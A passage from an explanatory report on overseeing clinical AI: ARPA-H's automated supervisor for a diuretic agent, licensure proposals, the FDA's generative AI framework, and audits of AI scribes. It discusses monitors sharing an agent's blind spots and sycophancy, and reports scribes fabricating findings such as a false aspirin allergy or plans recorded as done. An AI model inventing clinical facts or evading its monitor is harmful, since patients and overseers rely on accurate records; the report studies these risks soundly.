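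The supervisor matters a great deal because the agent can pass its tests while still making serious errors. The target for the agent's serious error rate is below 5% in the first year and below 3% in the second. If the rate is measured per decision, an agent could make 29 serious errors in a thousand decisions and still meet the second-year target. ARPA-H's programme manager, the cardiologist Haider Warraich, told Fierce Healthcare that the supervisor would be harder to build than the agent, but the agency chose three teams for the agent and only one for the supervisor.

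### How the supervisor would check a dose

The supervisor is meant to watch what patients tell the agent and what the agent does. It would assess how ill the patient is, how risky it would be to act or to do nothing, and how uncertain the agent's reasoning is. It would let the action go ahead or send it to a clinician. If the agent's reasoning deteriorated more generally, the supervisor could halt the agent and put it into a restricted safe mode.

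Stanford plans to do this in three stages, each needing more computation than the last. ARPA-H's announcement describes the stages in a single sentence, so the following example, which uses the woman with heart failure, is a guess at what each stage would do.

1. **Outlier filtering.** A cheap statistical check looks for anything unusual. Going from 40 mg to 80 mg of furosemide after a gain of two kilograms is ordinary. A gain of twenty kilograms overnight is not, and probably means that somebody else stood on the scale.
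2. **Rule-based screening.** The software compares the proposal with written rules. One might forbid doubling a diuretic for a patient who has had no kidney test in the past month. The rule gives the same answer every time, and a cardiologist can read it.
3. **An auditing agent.** For cases that need more thought, an AI agent researches the decision claim by claim. The diuretic agent may have relied on the claims that her weight rose because of fluid, that her kidneys are healthy and that she takes no interacting drugs. The auditor would look for evidence on each and write down its reason for accepting or rejecting it. A nurse who received the case could then go straight to the doubtful claim.

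Speed could be a problem. ARPA-H wants the supervisor to respond in under a second by the end of the second year. Scout, which also searches a chart in several steps, took a median of 40 seconds per task, and more than two and a half minutes for the slowest tenth of tasks. A thorough audit would probably have to delay the action or finish after it. A three-minute delay does no harm when the action is a prescription, but it is too long for a patient who has just reported chest pain.

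None of this supervises patients yet. ARPA-H announced that Stanford "will develop" the system. If the schedule began with the awards, the first prototypes are due around March 2027 and the trials would end in late 2029. Some parts of the agents are further along. Tempus is extending an existing app for patients, and Atman says its system already contains more than 9,000 explicit clinical criteria.

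### When the monitor has the same blind spot

The main objection to automated supervision is that the monitor may make the same mistakes as the system it monitors. If both are language models trained on similar text, the monitor may approve a false statement that the other model produced. That approval would make people more confident in the statement without making patients safer, and with no clinician reviewing each case, the error could reach every patient it applies to.

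One answer is to use different models. ARPA-H requires the Stanford team to develop and train the supervisor separately from the agents, partly to reduce "AI sycophancy", a model's tendency to agree with what it is given. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, describes a related approach in radiology, where a group of models checks another model's readings for brain bleeds and signals when confidence is low. Such checking is easier for a scan with a yes-or-no answer than for a treatment plan. The separation in ADVOCATE is also incomplete, because the programme doesn't fund new foundation models, the large general models that such systems are built on. The supervisor and the agents will therefore both start from existing models, and both will train on records from the same health systems.

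Using different models for the agent and the supervisor doesn't help when the information is missing. If both rely on the woman's record, and the record omits her ibuprofen, both will miss it.

Fixed rules can help here. A rule could block any increase in a diuretic until the agent has asked the patient about painkillers, and it would work even if neither model treated the question as important. Updoc's agent will have to pass every proposed action through rules clinicians wrote, and Atman's makes its clinical decisions in a rules engine outside the language model. But somebody has to think of the rule, and the rule has to run at the right moment. Scout had a check meant to stop it from answering without evidence. In May 2026 Duke found that if one component failed partway through a task, the check could miss the failure. Duke moved the check to just before the final answer and now tests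 it before every release.

The remaining safeguard is evaluation by people who built neither system. The Johns Hopkins laboratory will test both with unusual cases, though its synthetic patients can only have the problems their designers thought to include. The trials at the end are a stronger test because they count hospital admissions, emergency visits and deaths, which can be measured without relying on a model. If the agent and the supervisor both failed to ask about ibuprofen, more of their patients would be hospitalized with kidney damage than under usual care, unless doctors failed to ask just as often.

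## The view that AI should earn autonomy through tests and supervised stages

Medicine already gives authority in stages to new doctors, who still make mistakes. They pass exams, treat patients under close supervision, and do more alone as their supervisors see that the work is sound. Several researchers want regulators to handle clinical AI in much the same way, by examining it, having clinicians review its early cases, and then loosening supervision one task at a time. The AMA's principle that agents must earn clinical authority through evidence is similar, though the AMA opposes licensing AI as a physician. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a related approach but has not adopted any of it.

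### How a licence for AI would work

Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) discussed licensing AI in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, while Congress was considering a bill to let it prescribe without human sign-off. They thought large language models would strain the FDA's clearance process, through which the agency had cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks. A table reproduced by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, matches their stages for AI with those of a doctor's training. The software would pass "AI national board examinations" and then serve a "residency", a supervised pilot at a nationally accredited centre.

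Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel developed the idea in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, published in JAMA in April 2026. The paper covers agents that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. As Bergman described the stages to Penn LDI, the AI would first have to match or beat the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US Medical Licensing Examination, and on any relevant specialty exam. It would then work in a particular clinic while clinicians reviewed its cases, until it had performed adequately on a set number of patients. It would get a licence only after that, for a defined scope in that clinic, which might include taking histories and recommending next steps but not prescribing. The licence would last a year or two, with monitoring throughout.

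Bergman and his co-authors want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developer fees, to run this process. Its certification would bind the states, but health systems would still have to test the AI on their own patients.

The FDA cites this paper together with one by Patel and Blumenthal in JAMA Health Forum (2026). It is apparently summarizing the two when it reports the conclusion that generative AI is "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for current device regulation (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). In the FDA's summary, the proposed remedy also includes periodic re-evaluation and public reporting of results. Freyer, Jayabalan and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming regulatory barriers to the implementation of AI agents in healthcare*, likewise argue that rules for static devices don't suit autonomous agents,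 and call for adaptive oversight and more flexible routes to approval.

Some advocates would rather states granted the licences. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, would make autonomous clinical AI a new class of healthcare provider that states could pay. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) has separate licences for informational and autonomous roles, and separate risk tiers for preventive and critical conditions. It would also forbid regulations that protect the economic interests of "human incumbents". Bergman would discourage states from certifying clinical competence because he wants a single federal minimum. Without that minimum, a developer that failed in a strict state could presumably apply in a lenient one.

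### The argument from access to care

Bergman gives the example of a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its doctors, where patients wait weeks or drive for hours. AI can help the remaining clinicians see more people, but the number of clinicians still limits how many, and the extra volume may burn them out. He argues that only systems working with little or no supervision can add real capacity. On this argument, supporters of strict per-output review tend to underestimate the harm it does, since some of these patients would see nobody without such systems. An agent somewhat worse than a good cardiologist could still be much better for a patient than a three-month wait.

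Supervised stages would be difficult at the clinic in the example, which has few people to supervise the AI's early cases or take over cases outside its scope. Doctors elsewhere could do both by video, but doctors are scarce. The AI could not qualify at a well-staffed hospital and then move to the clinic, because its licence would cover only the setting in which it had worked.

The paper's co-authors also disagree about where this leads. Wachter has written that the best care will come from physicians with AI, and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". Emanuel and his co-authors on *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, the August JAMA essay against keeping humans in the loop, expect AI alone to do better at cognitive work such as taking a history or managing a chronic disease. Places without doctors would get the second-best kind of care if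 Wachter is right, or get the best kind early if Emanuel is. Either way, their patients would be the first exposed to any errors the tests had missed.

### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It is not draft or final guidance, and it doesn't change policy or specify what evidence companies will need. The FDA also leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses. New policy may be years away. The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but issued key guidance only years later.

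The FDA is considering what it calls a competency-based approach, which borrows from how doctors train and qualify. The agency does not propose a licence and would still authorise a particular product for a particular use. Companies would test the finished product, not just the language model inside it.

#### Activity and consequence

The FDA would first place each function on a grid. One axis is what the software does. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on this axis: giving information without directing anyone, directing an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting alone. The other axis is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause.

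A risk score for the woman with heart failure is at the low end of the first axis. Telling her to take an extra water pill directs an action. An agent that doubles her furosemide is acting under supervision if it waits for a nurse to agree, and alone if it doesn't.

Because of the second axis, a system's ranking doesn't depend on autonomy alone. Starting clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke without a doctor is riskier than prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without one, because clot-dissolving drugs can cause fatal bleeding. Software that only gives information can also rank high. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies bring AI devices to the FDA, gives the examples of advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department and telling a patient how to adjust long-acting insulin.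 By contrast, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low.

The FDA would judge how directive advice is by its substance, so avoiding the word "should" or adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't make it less directive, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). A chat can start with general information and drift into instructions, so the FDA is considering testing whole conversations. Software for patients may rank higher than the same software for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer.

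The grid has limited practical use so far. Covington notes that the FDA hasn't said how much evidence each region would require, or how the regions relate to the existing device classes. Tools that write clinical notes may not count as devices, so the tool that left the ibuprofen out of its draft might never undergo these tests.

#### The ten benchmarking elements

The next step is benchmarking, which means running the product through many test cases away from patients. Innolitics reproduces the FDA's ten elements, and a company would use the ones that fit its product.

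| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger and escalating | Time to escalation as a case worsens; false reassurance; needless escalation |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation and to drift in long chats; needless refusals |
| Safety | Calibration and deferral | False confidence on contested or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Guidelines, contraindications, drug interactions, special populations |
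| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions; settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Quantitative analysis | Doses by weight and kidney function; unit conversions; implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Health literacy, empathy, coercive language, automation bias |
| Generalisability | Robustness | Consistency across repeated runs, rewordings and long conversations |
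| Generalisability | Subgroup performance | Results by demographic group, dialect, accent and literacy |
| Agentic | Planning and acting | Safe plans; noticing tool errors; human checkpoints before irreversible actions |

Several of these apply to the diuretic agent. It should ask about painkillers even though the record lists none, and it should question an overnight weight gain of twenty kilograms. The agentic element would cover whether it notices that the pharmacy system failed to cancel the old prescription, and whether it stops to check with a person before an irreversible step.

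Companies would set the scoring method and pass mark before testing. The experts who grade the answers would have to be independent of both the company and the developer of the underlying model, as would any language model used as a grader. Public test sets are a weak basis for judging a model, since it may have seen the questions in training.

Deciding what counts as a pass is harder. Where no single answer is right, the FDA suggests comparing the product with the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or with "a median clinician in practice". Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the FDA never explains how companies should derive acceptance criteria for software whose outputs vary, which she thinks it should have done first. The median also depends on which clinicians are included. For treating heart failure, it would be lower among general practitioners than among cardiologists,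 and a company would naturally prefer the lower standard.

#### Five kinds of clinical confirmation

Good benchmark scores may not carry over to a clinic, so the FDA describes five ways to confirm them, in order of rising rigour and exposure of patients. A prospective study would not be necessary for every product. For the diuretic agent, they might look like this:

1. In a *retrospective evaluation*, the agent works through the weights, messages and blood results of past patients.
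2. In a *shadow deployment*, it proposes doses for current patients, but the clinic records the proposals without showing them to anyone who treats those patients.
3. *Standardised patients*, who are trained actors, talk to it as if they had heart failure.
4. In *clinician adjudication*, experts judge what it did in real cases, sometimes without knowing whether the decision came from the AI.
5. In a *prospective study*, which may be a randomised trial, researchers follow new patients and count what happens to them.

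A more rigorous test isn't always more likely to find a given fault. Past records can't show that the agent fails to ask about ibuprofen if nobody recorded that the patient was taking it. An actor playing a patient can expose that fault in one conversation by mentioning ibuprofen only if asked. A shadow deployment comes close to practice without endangering anyone, but it can't show what a patient would have done with the agent's advice. Only the last stage can show whether patients end up in hospital more or less often.

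#### More uncertainty before release

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks before release if the company monitors it more closely afterwards. The monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks at intervals, having clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, and watching for drift. Software supervisors might do some of this monitoring, as in ADVOCATE, but someone would have to evaluate the supervisors too.

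Innolitics thinks the arguments strongly favor this trade. A study before release covers one version of the software in one population, months before launch, and its cost can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells the engineering for such monitoring, but its point that a study covers only one version is sound. A trial of the diuretic agent that ended in spring would provide only a little evidence about the model running in autumn.

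This approach is weakest between a product's release and the discovery that it causes harm. Patients bear the risk in that period, and monitoring protects later patients only if it detects the harm and somebody then withdraws the product. A company with paying customers has reasons to delay withdrawing it. The FDA asks how to divide the monitoring between manufacturers, hospitals, clinicians and others, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). If they all share the duty, each could easily leave it to the others.

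Lenz doubts that much will change soon. Existing guidance already lets data collected after release fill some gaps in the evidence on effectiveness, but in her experience the FDA has been reluctant to accept this. Stronger controls after release may also need new legal powers. The FDA is trying something similar on a small scale. MedTech Dive reports that the agency's TEMPO pilot exempts participants from premarket authorisation while they collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

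### Responses to the FDA

The comment period closed on 19 October. The FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The AMA called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. That broadly fits the FDA's grid, and it is milder than the AMA's position that physicians have to be in the loop.

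The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks for refinements. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and model developers, warns that a framework badly calibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It also wants the rules to center on patient safety and clinician oversight.

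Provider groups were more concerned with who does the work. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that they want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate their products. That is true of the model itself, but Bergman treats testing at each site as non-negotiable. His argument is stronger, since no developer could have set each hospital's sepsis threshold without local data. A small clinic would need help with this testing, and the FDA is considering whether independent organisations could carry out parts of the assessment.

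### How far an AI resembles a trainee

Supervisors can trust a trainee with new tasks partly because human skills go together in familiar ways. A resident who manages warfarin well can almost certainly add up a day's doses. Models are less predictable. Duke's Scout could answer questions about a chart and still add up the doses incorrectly. Emanuel and his co-authors say that generative AI already rivals or outperforms licensed physicians at five cognitive tasks, including diagnosis. If so, the leading models would pass the licensing exam easily, and a hospital would learn little from a pass about which odd mistakes remained.

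Proponents respond by drawing narrower conclusions. Bergman's licence covers a defined scope in one setting, and the FDA's elements test arithmetic and consistency separately. This is a good reply, but it makes earning autonomy much slower than it is in a human career. Each new task needs its own evidence, so a year of handling diuretics safely does little to qualify an agent to handle blood thinners.

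A developer may also update the language model underneath a product without the product's maker having asked for it, and a two-year licence could outlast several versions. The FDA suggests using the original benchmark scores as a baseline and repeating the tests after each change. Companies could describe planned changes in advance, though Hall Render notes that this is hard to do for generative systems. The FDA also raises the idea of a voluntary, confidential file in which model developers would describe their models and commit to giving notice of updates, but concedes that they have "limited incentive to disclose". Innolitics has proposed rerunning tests every night to catch unannounced changes. Repeating the supervised stage takes much more work than repeating a benchmark. After a large update, a careful hospital would have to put the agent back under review for a while, as it might with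 a doctor returning from a long absence.

An agent can repeat one fault across every patient, and this is the hardest of its differences from a resident to address. Suppose clinicians review 500 of the diuretic agent's dose changes and find no serious errors. Dividing three by the number of cases gives a rough upper limit on the error rate, here 0.6%, with 95% confidence if later cases resemble the reviewed ones. At that limit, a resident who made 1,000 such decisions a year would make six serious errors, while an agent that made 100,000 would make 600, perhaps all in patients with the same kidney disease. So the agent needs a longer supervised stage than the resident did, or a slower expansion afterwards.

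Proponents can reply that Duke could correct a shared fault in Scout for all its users at once, whereas retraining 1,000 doctors would take much longer. But someone has to find the fault first, and a rare one may not appear in the supervised cases at all.

*Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial by three doctors (Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye, 2025), calls licensure a "clever thought experiment" and raises the problems of deciding who is responsible and finding regulators with enough expertise. Bressman and his co-authors would move liability towards developers as the AI gains autonomy, at least for lower-risk functions. Bressman also worries about "never-skilling", in which young clinicians never learn work that the AI has taken over. If agents handle simple diuretic changes, hospitals may eventually run short of people who know enough to supervise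 an agent before it earns autonomy.

### Questions that divide the three views

Few people on any side would let an untested agent treat patients alone. They disagree about when review of each case can stop and what should replace it, and much of that depends on questions that evidence could help to settle:

1. What kinds of error does the software make, and how often? The answer affects whether a quick read is enough or someone has to go back to the source or the totals.
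2. Do clinicians catch errors when they review outputs? Per-output review depends on it entirely. Staged autonomy depends on it too, because the reviewers of the early cases decide whether the agent moves on.
3. Can samples and automated monitors find what reviewers miss, soon enough to matter? People who would watch the whole system rely on this from the start. People who favour stages rely on it once supervision loosens, as does the FDA if it accepts more uncertainty before release.
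4. Where can a person still step in once nobody has to approve each action? Later intervention points work only if someone is available and the action can be undone.
5. How much evidence justifies the next stage, and what sends the agent back? An agent might have to match a specialist, a median clinician or the care that patients now get, which may be none. Utah's prescription-renewal pilot, which is built in stages, offers an early test.
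6. Who answers for harm when nobody approved the decision? A named clinician is the simplest answer, but it becomes less fair as that clinician sees fewer of the cases.

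## What goes wrong in AI-written notes and summaries

Researchers have studied the errors of ambient scribes more closely than those of AI-written summaries, so the scribes come first here.

### How a scribe turns a conversation into a note

*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes how doctors at Stanford use Microsoft's scribe, DAX Copilot. The doctor records the conversation on a phone. Within minutes after the recording ends, the software fills in four sections of the note: the history of the illness, the physical examination, the results, and the assessment and plan. Another section documents that the doctor told the patient about the scribe and reviewed the draft. Errors can enter when the software turns speech into a transcript and when it turns the transcript into a note.

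An AI-drafted note is limited by what the recording captures. An emergency physician quoted in *AI-Powered Ambient Scribe Technology Experiences Among Emergency Physicians* found DAX hard to use because of noise, elderly patients and gestures such as nodding. Scribes that work from sound alone also miss whatever nobody mentions. If the cardiologist presses the heart failure patient's ankle and sees a dent that indicates fluid but doesn't mention it, the draft will leave out the swelling.

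Transcripts often get drug names wrong. At the Dutch clinic in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, the stomach drug pantoprazole was transcribed as "plantenzorg" (plant care). A reader would notice that, but might miss one plausible product replacing another. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a scribe that replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with cetirizine, an antihistamine, presumably because the names sound alike. Healthwatch England, a patients' watchdog, has found scribes getting drugs and diagnoses wrong (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*).

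A language model then writes the note. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, separates this step from transcription because deciding what is clinically relevant and what to leave out takes judgment. The note can therefore be bad even if the transcript is perfect.

The mention of the patient's ibuprofen could have been lost at any of these stages. The doctor may have stopped recording before the patient brought it up while reaching for her coat, the software may have misheard the word, or the language model may have treated a remark about a bad knee as small talk. The notes would look the same in each case, but a better language model would reliably help only with the third problem.

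When the doctor signs the draft, it becomes part of the medical record, and other people and software will read it as an account of what happened.

### Kinds of error

Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes in the summer of 2026. All of these examples come from their audit:

| Kind of error | In the consultation | In the note |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | A phone call in which the clinician says an examination is impossible | A physical examination describing the rash |
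| Omission | The clinician asks about allergies and the patient answers | A prescription, but no allergy status |
| Wrong attribution | The patient's maternal grandmother had cancer | The patient's mother had cancer |
| Lost or reversed negation | The patient has swollen, red knees | The patient denies swelling and redness |
| Plan recorded as done | The patient still has to book a heart tracing | The clinic performed the tracing today |

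Some errors don't fit these categories. One clinician proposed a thumb splint, then immediately chose a wrist brace instead. Two of the scribes recorded the thumb splint as applied. A reviewer who only searched the transcript for "thumb splint" would find apparent support for the error.

Scribes also fill gaps in the audio with invented details. When a patient's name was inaudible, one product called the patient Gemzar, a brand of chemotherapy. More seriously, when a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to the allergy question, a scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy. Doctors give aspirin for a suspected heart attack, so a later doctor who trusted the record might withhold it.

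An error like the false aspirin allergy can spread because clinicians reuse old text. Wrenn and colleagues (2010), cited by Fox and colleagues, found 54% to 78% duplication across successive hospital notes. AI summaries can also repeat the error, and checking a summary against the record would not catch it because the record contains it too.

### What researchers have measured

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, checked AI-written notes sentence by sentence. They ran 18 experiments, each with 25 consultation transcripts, mostly from mock primary-care visits. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote the notes, and the experiments varied its instructions and the steps it followed. Two doctors checked each note against its transcript and each transcript against its note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.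 An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected.

| | Fabrications | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in notes | 49,590 in transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues count any unsupported content as a hallucination, so about 30% of the first column is reversed negations. They stress that a fabrication was more likely to be major than an omission was (44% against 17%). But omissions were so much more common that the notes had more than three major omissions for every major fabrication.

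The results also depended heavily on how the team used the model. When the team had GPT-4 extract a list of facts before writing, 25 notes contained 25 major fabrications and 47 major omissions. A later set-up produced two major fabrications and no major omissions in the same number of notes. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, which was developing its own note-writing product, and they chose the best set-ups after seeing the results. The best figures may therefore somewhat understate the errors.

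Randomised trials of commercial scribes in clinics have mainly tested whether they reduce doctors' workload and burnout. In the UCLA trial reported in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), 238 doctors used DAX Copilot, Nabla or their usual methods from November 2024 to January 2025. Nabla cut the time spent writing notes by 9.5% compared with usual methods, while DAX made no significant difference. The evidence on accuracy comes from a survey, in which users of both scribes said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". HealthDay reported that most were omissions.

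The researchers recorded one mild adverse event across roughly 15,000 visits in which doctors used an AI scribe. This offers some reassurance about immediate, obvious harm, but little evidence about delayed harm. An omission from a note could lead to the wrong dose months later, after the two-month trial has ended, without anyone connecting the dose to the note.

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a trial in which 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin started using the scribe Abridge in three waves. A random sample of 7,966 notes averaged 4.44 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness, apparently out of 5. The trial's tools included a language model acting as judge, which probably gave these scores. The averages don't show how many notes were dangerous, but accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.93, which suggests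 that some notes scored much lower than the rest.

In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024, 31 physicians judged 356 notes that an AI scribe had drafted for them, usually on the day of the visit (Taylor 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). They found omissions in 18% of the drafts, fabrications in 11.5%, and real information that the scribe had wrongly included or misattributed in 9.3%. In 5.3%, they found an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. The physicians had volunteered to try the scribe early. They also relied partly on memory, so they could easily have missed omissions of details they had forgotten themselves.

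The audit by Fox and colleagues is the most recent of these measurements. The team captured most of its 565 notes in August 2026 and the rest in June, but the scribe companies didn't disclose which versions were running. AI models flagged 5,898 possible errors that seemed important enough to check. Two models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, tried to refute each one, and a third settled their disagreements. The remaining 618 errors affected 31.3% of the notes. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share to 24.8%. A scribe with access to the patient's record might have avoided some of those.

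Clinicians who checked samples of the surviving findings agreed with 32 of 33. But they checked only errors that the models had already found, and models are poor at detecting omissions. In a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), AI judges did little better than chance at this task.

The evidence on AI-written summaries is thinner. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of such summaries, gives published fabrication rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. It also cites a review by Bednarczyk and colleagues in which only one of 30 studies analysed the risks to patients. Stanford's automated monitor found 2.33 unsupported claims per chart summary in late 2025. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), AI-written summaries for patients moving from the emergency department to a ward averaged 4.52 out of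 5 for correctness and 4.06 for patient safety, while physicians' summaries averaged 4.90 and 4.50. The AI summaries in that study came from models much less capable than today's.

### Why the rates differ so much

A rate of 1.47% and a rate of 31% can describe notes of similar quality, because one counts sentences and the other counts notes. To convert the first kind into the second, suppose that a doctor sees 16 patients a day and that each note has 29 sentences, the average in Asgari and colleagues' study. Suppose also that every sentence has the same independent chance of containing a major fabrication, which was 84 in 12,999, or about 0.65%. The chance that a note contains at least one is then

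1 − (1 − 0.0065)^29 ≈ 17%,

or nearly three notes a day. Counting minor fabrications too, it is 35%, or between five and six notes. The same calculation for major omissions, using 110 transcript sentences per visit, gives about 47%, or seven or eight notes a day.

Errors tend to cluster, since a noisy recording can produce several in one note. Fewer notes are therefore faulty than if errors were independent, but each faulty note has more errors. Fox and colleagues estimate that their 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors. Scattered at random, these would have affected about 37% of the notes, not far above the 31% they observed. Which set-up the doctor uses matters more than this clustering. Asgari and colleagues' later set-up produced two major fabrications and no major omissions in 25 notes. At that rate, the doctor would see about one major error a day.

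The reported error rate also depends on how severe an error must be to count. About a third of the Davis drafts had some quality concern, but only 5.3% had one the physicians considered serious, so a vendor and a critic could quote very different figures from the same 356 notes. The physicians graded severity by their own judgment. On their five-point scale, one example of a 3 was a false statement that a patient took methadone, and one example of a 4 was a false statement that a patient had diabetes, but another doctor might reasonably have reversed the two scores.

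The measured error rate may depend most on who judges the notes and what the judge counts as an error. Fox and colleagues took 1,295 proposed errors from 115 notes and had the same model review them under two instructions. Under a strict instruction to refute anything it defensibly could, the model upheld 9.3% of the proposed errors, leaving 27.8% of the notes with at least one. When told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing, it upheld 79%, leaving 96.5% of the notes with at least one. GPT-5.5, working alone under the strict instruction, found errors in 54.8% of the notes. Human judges would not easily settle the matter either, since in a study Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians agreed only weakly about which flagged errors were genuine.

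The standard also affects which errors seem most common. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors in the human-reviewed audits that Fox and colleagues compared with their own, but 23% in theirs, partly because their strict reviewers often didn't count an omission if the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Yet 15.4% of their notes had an omission, close to the 18% at Davis. A hospital comparing two products would need the same people to judge both, by the same rules and on the same visits.

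### Are clinicians' own notes any better?

Doctors also leave things out and write down things that nobody mentioned. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from the same kind of transcripts, and the clinicians' notes contained slightly more fabrications than the AI notes but fewer omissions. They also cite Moramarco and colleagues, who found about one error and four omissions in the average human-written note. The 450 notes in the GPT-4 study averaged 0.4 fabrications and 3.8 omissions, but Moramarco and colleagues counted differently, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

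Other comparisons favor people. Fox and colleagues describe an evaluation by Palm and colleagues (2025), who worked for an AI scribe vendor. Reviewers found fabrications in 31% of the AI scribe's notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. Fox and colleagues also describe a larger test by Reddy and colleagues (2026), in which thirty raters scored notes from eleven AI scribes and eighteen human note-takers without knowing which were which. The human notes scored higher on every measure of quality. The gap may be smaller when AI is compared with human scribes. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a comparison by Morey and colleagues over 710 emergency visits, in which Abridge's notes were about as good as human scribes' notes for adults but worse for children.

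These comparisons may overstate how good clinicians' notes are. Someone writing a note for a study, with a transcript or a standard case to work from, is likely to do better than a cardiologist writing from memory after a full clinic, who could also forget the ibuprofen. But a cardiologist who examined the patient knows what the ankle looked like even if nobody described it aloud, and a study based on transcripts doesn't account for that knowledge. None of these studies shows how many errors remain after a doctor corrects the scribe's draft, which is the version that ends up in the record.

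## Whether clinicians catch errors in drafts

Reviewing each output protects patients only if the reviewer notices the errors. Researchers have mostly studied how reviewers handle errors in replies to patients' messages and in advice about diagnoses, where they can plant a mistake and see who finds it.

### Errors planted in replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test, which PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises. They gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area 18 messages from patients, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four of the replies contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the flawed replies. Each flawed reply was missed by at least 13 of the 20, and only one physician fixed all four.

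According to epocrates, a medical reference service, physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unchanged. They missed the error in about 67%, so they must have edited roughly a quarter of the flawed drafts and still left the error in. Anyone relying on a log of edits would have counted those as real reviews. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe.

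The study was small, and the physicians were answering patients they didn't know, as staff in a central pool often do. A doctor who knew the patient might have caught more errors. Even with a second reviewer, 44% of the flawed replies would still go out if the two worked independently and each missed two-thirds of them.

Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, studied how a draft changes what a doctor writes. In 2023, six radiation oncologists in Boston answered simulated messages from cancer patients, first unaided and then by editing GPT-4's replies until they were fit to send. The doctors rated the unedited drafts 156 times. They saw a risk of severe harm in 11 of those ratings and a risk of death in one, mostly because the draft misjudged or failed to convey how urgent the problem was.

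The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169 and the edited versions 160. The edited replies were also much closer in content to the drafts than to the doctors' own replies. GPT-4 gave more education and self-care advice than the doctors did, and was less likely to tell the patient to come in. If the woman with heart failure asked about her swollen ankles, a doctor who would otherwise have told her to come in the next day might send her two paragraphs on salt and raising her legs.

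Agreement between doctors on the content of replies rose from 0.10 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Doctors who agree because they have read the same draft will also share its mistakes. Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors were adopting the model's assessment of the patient along with its wording. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the harm rate is a poor guide to drafts in 2026. The tendency to adopt a finished draft depends more on the doctors than on the model, and it may well be stronger now that the drafts are better.

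### What clinicians do with drafts in live use

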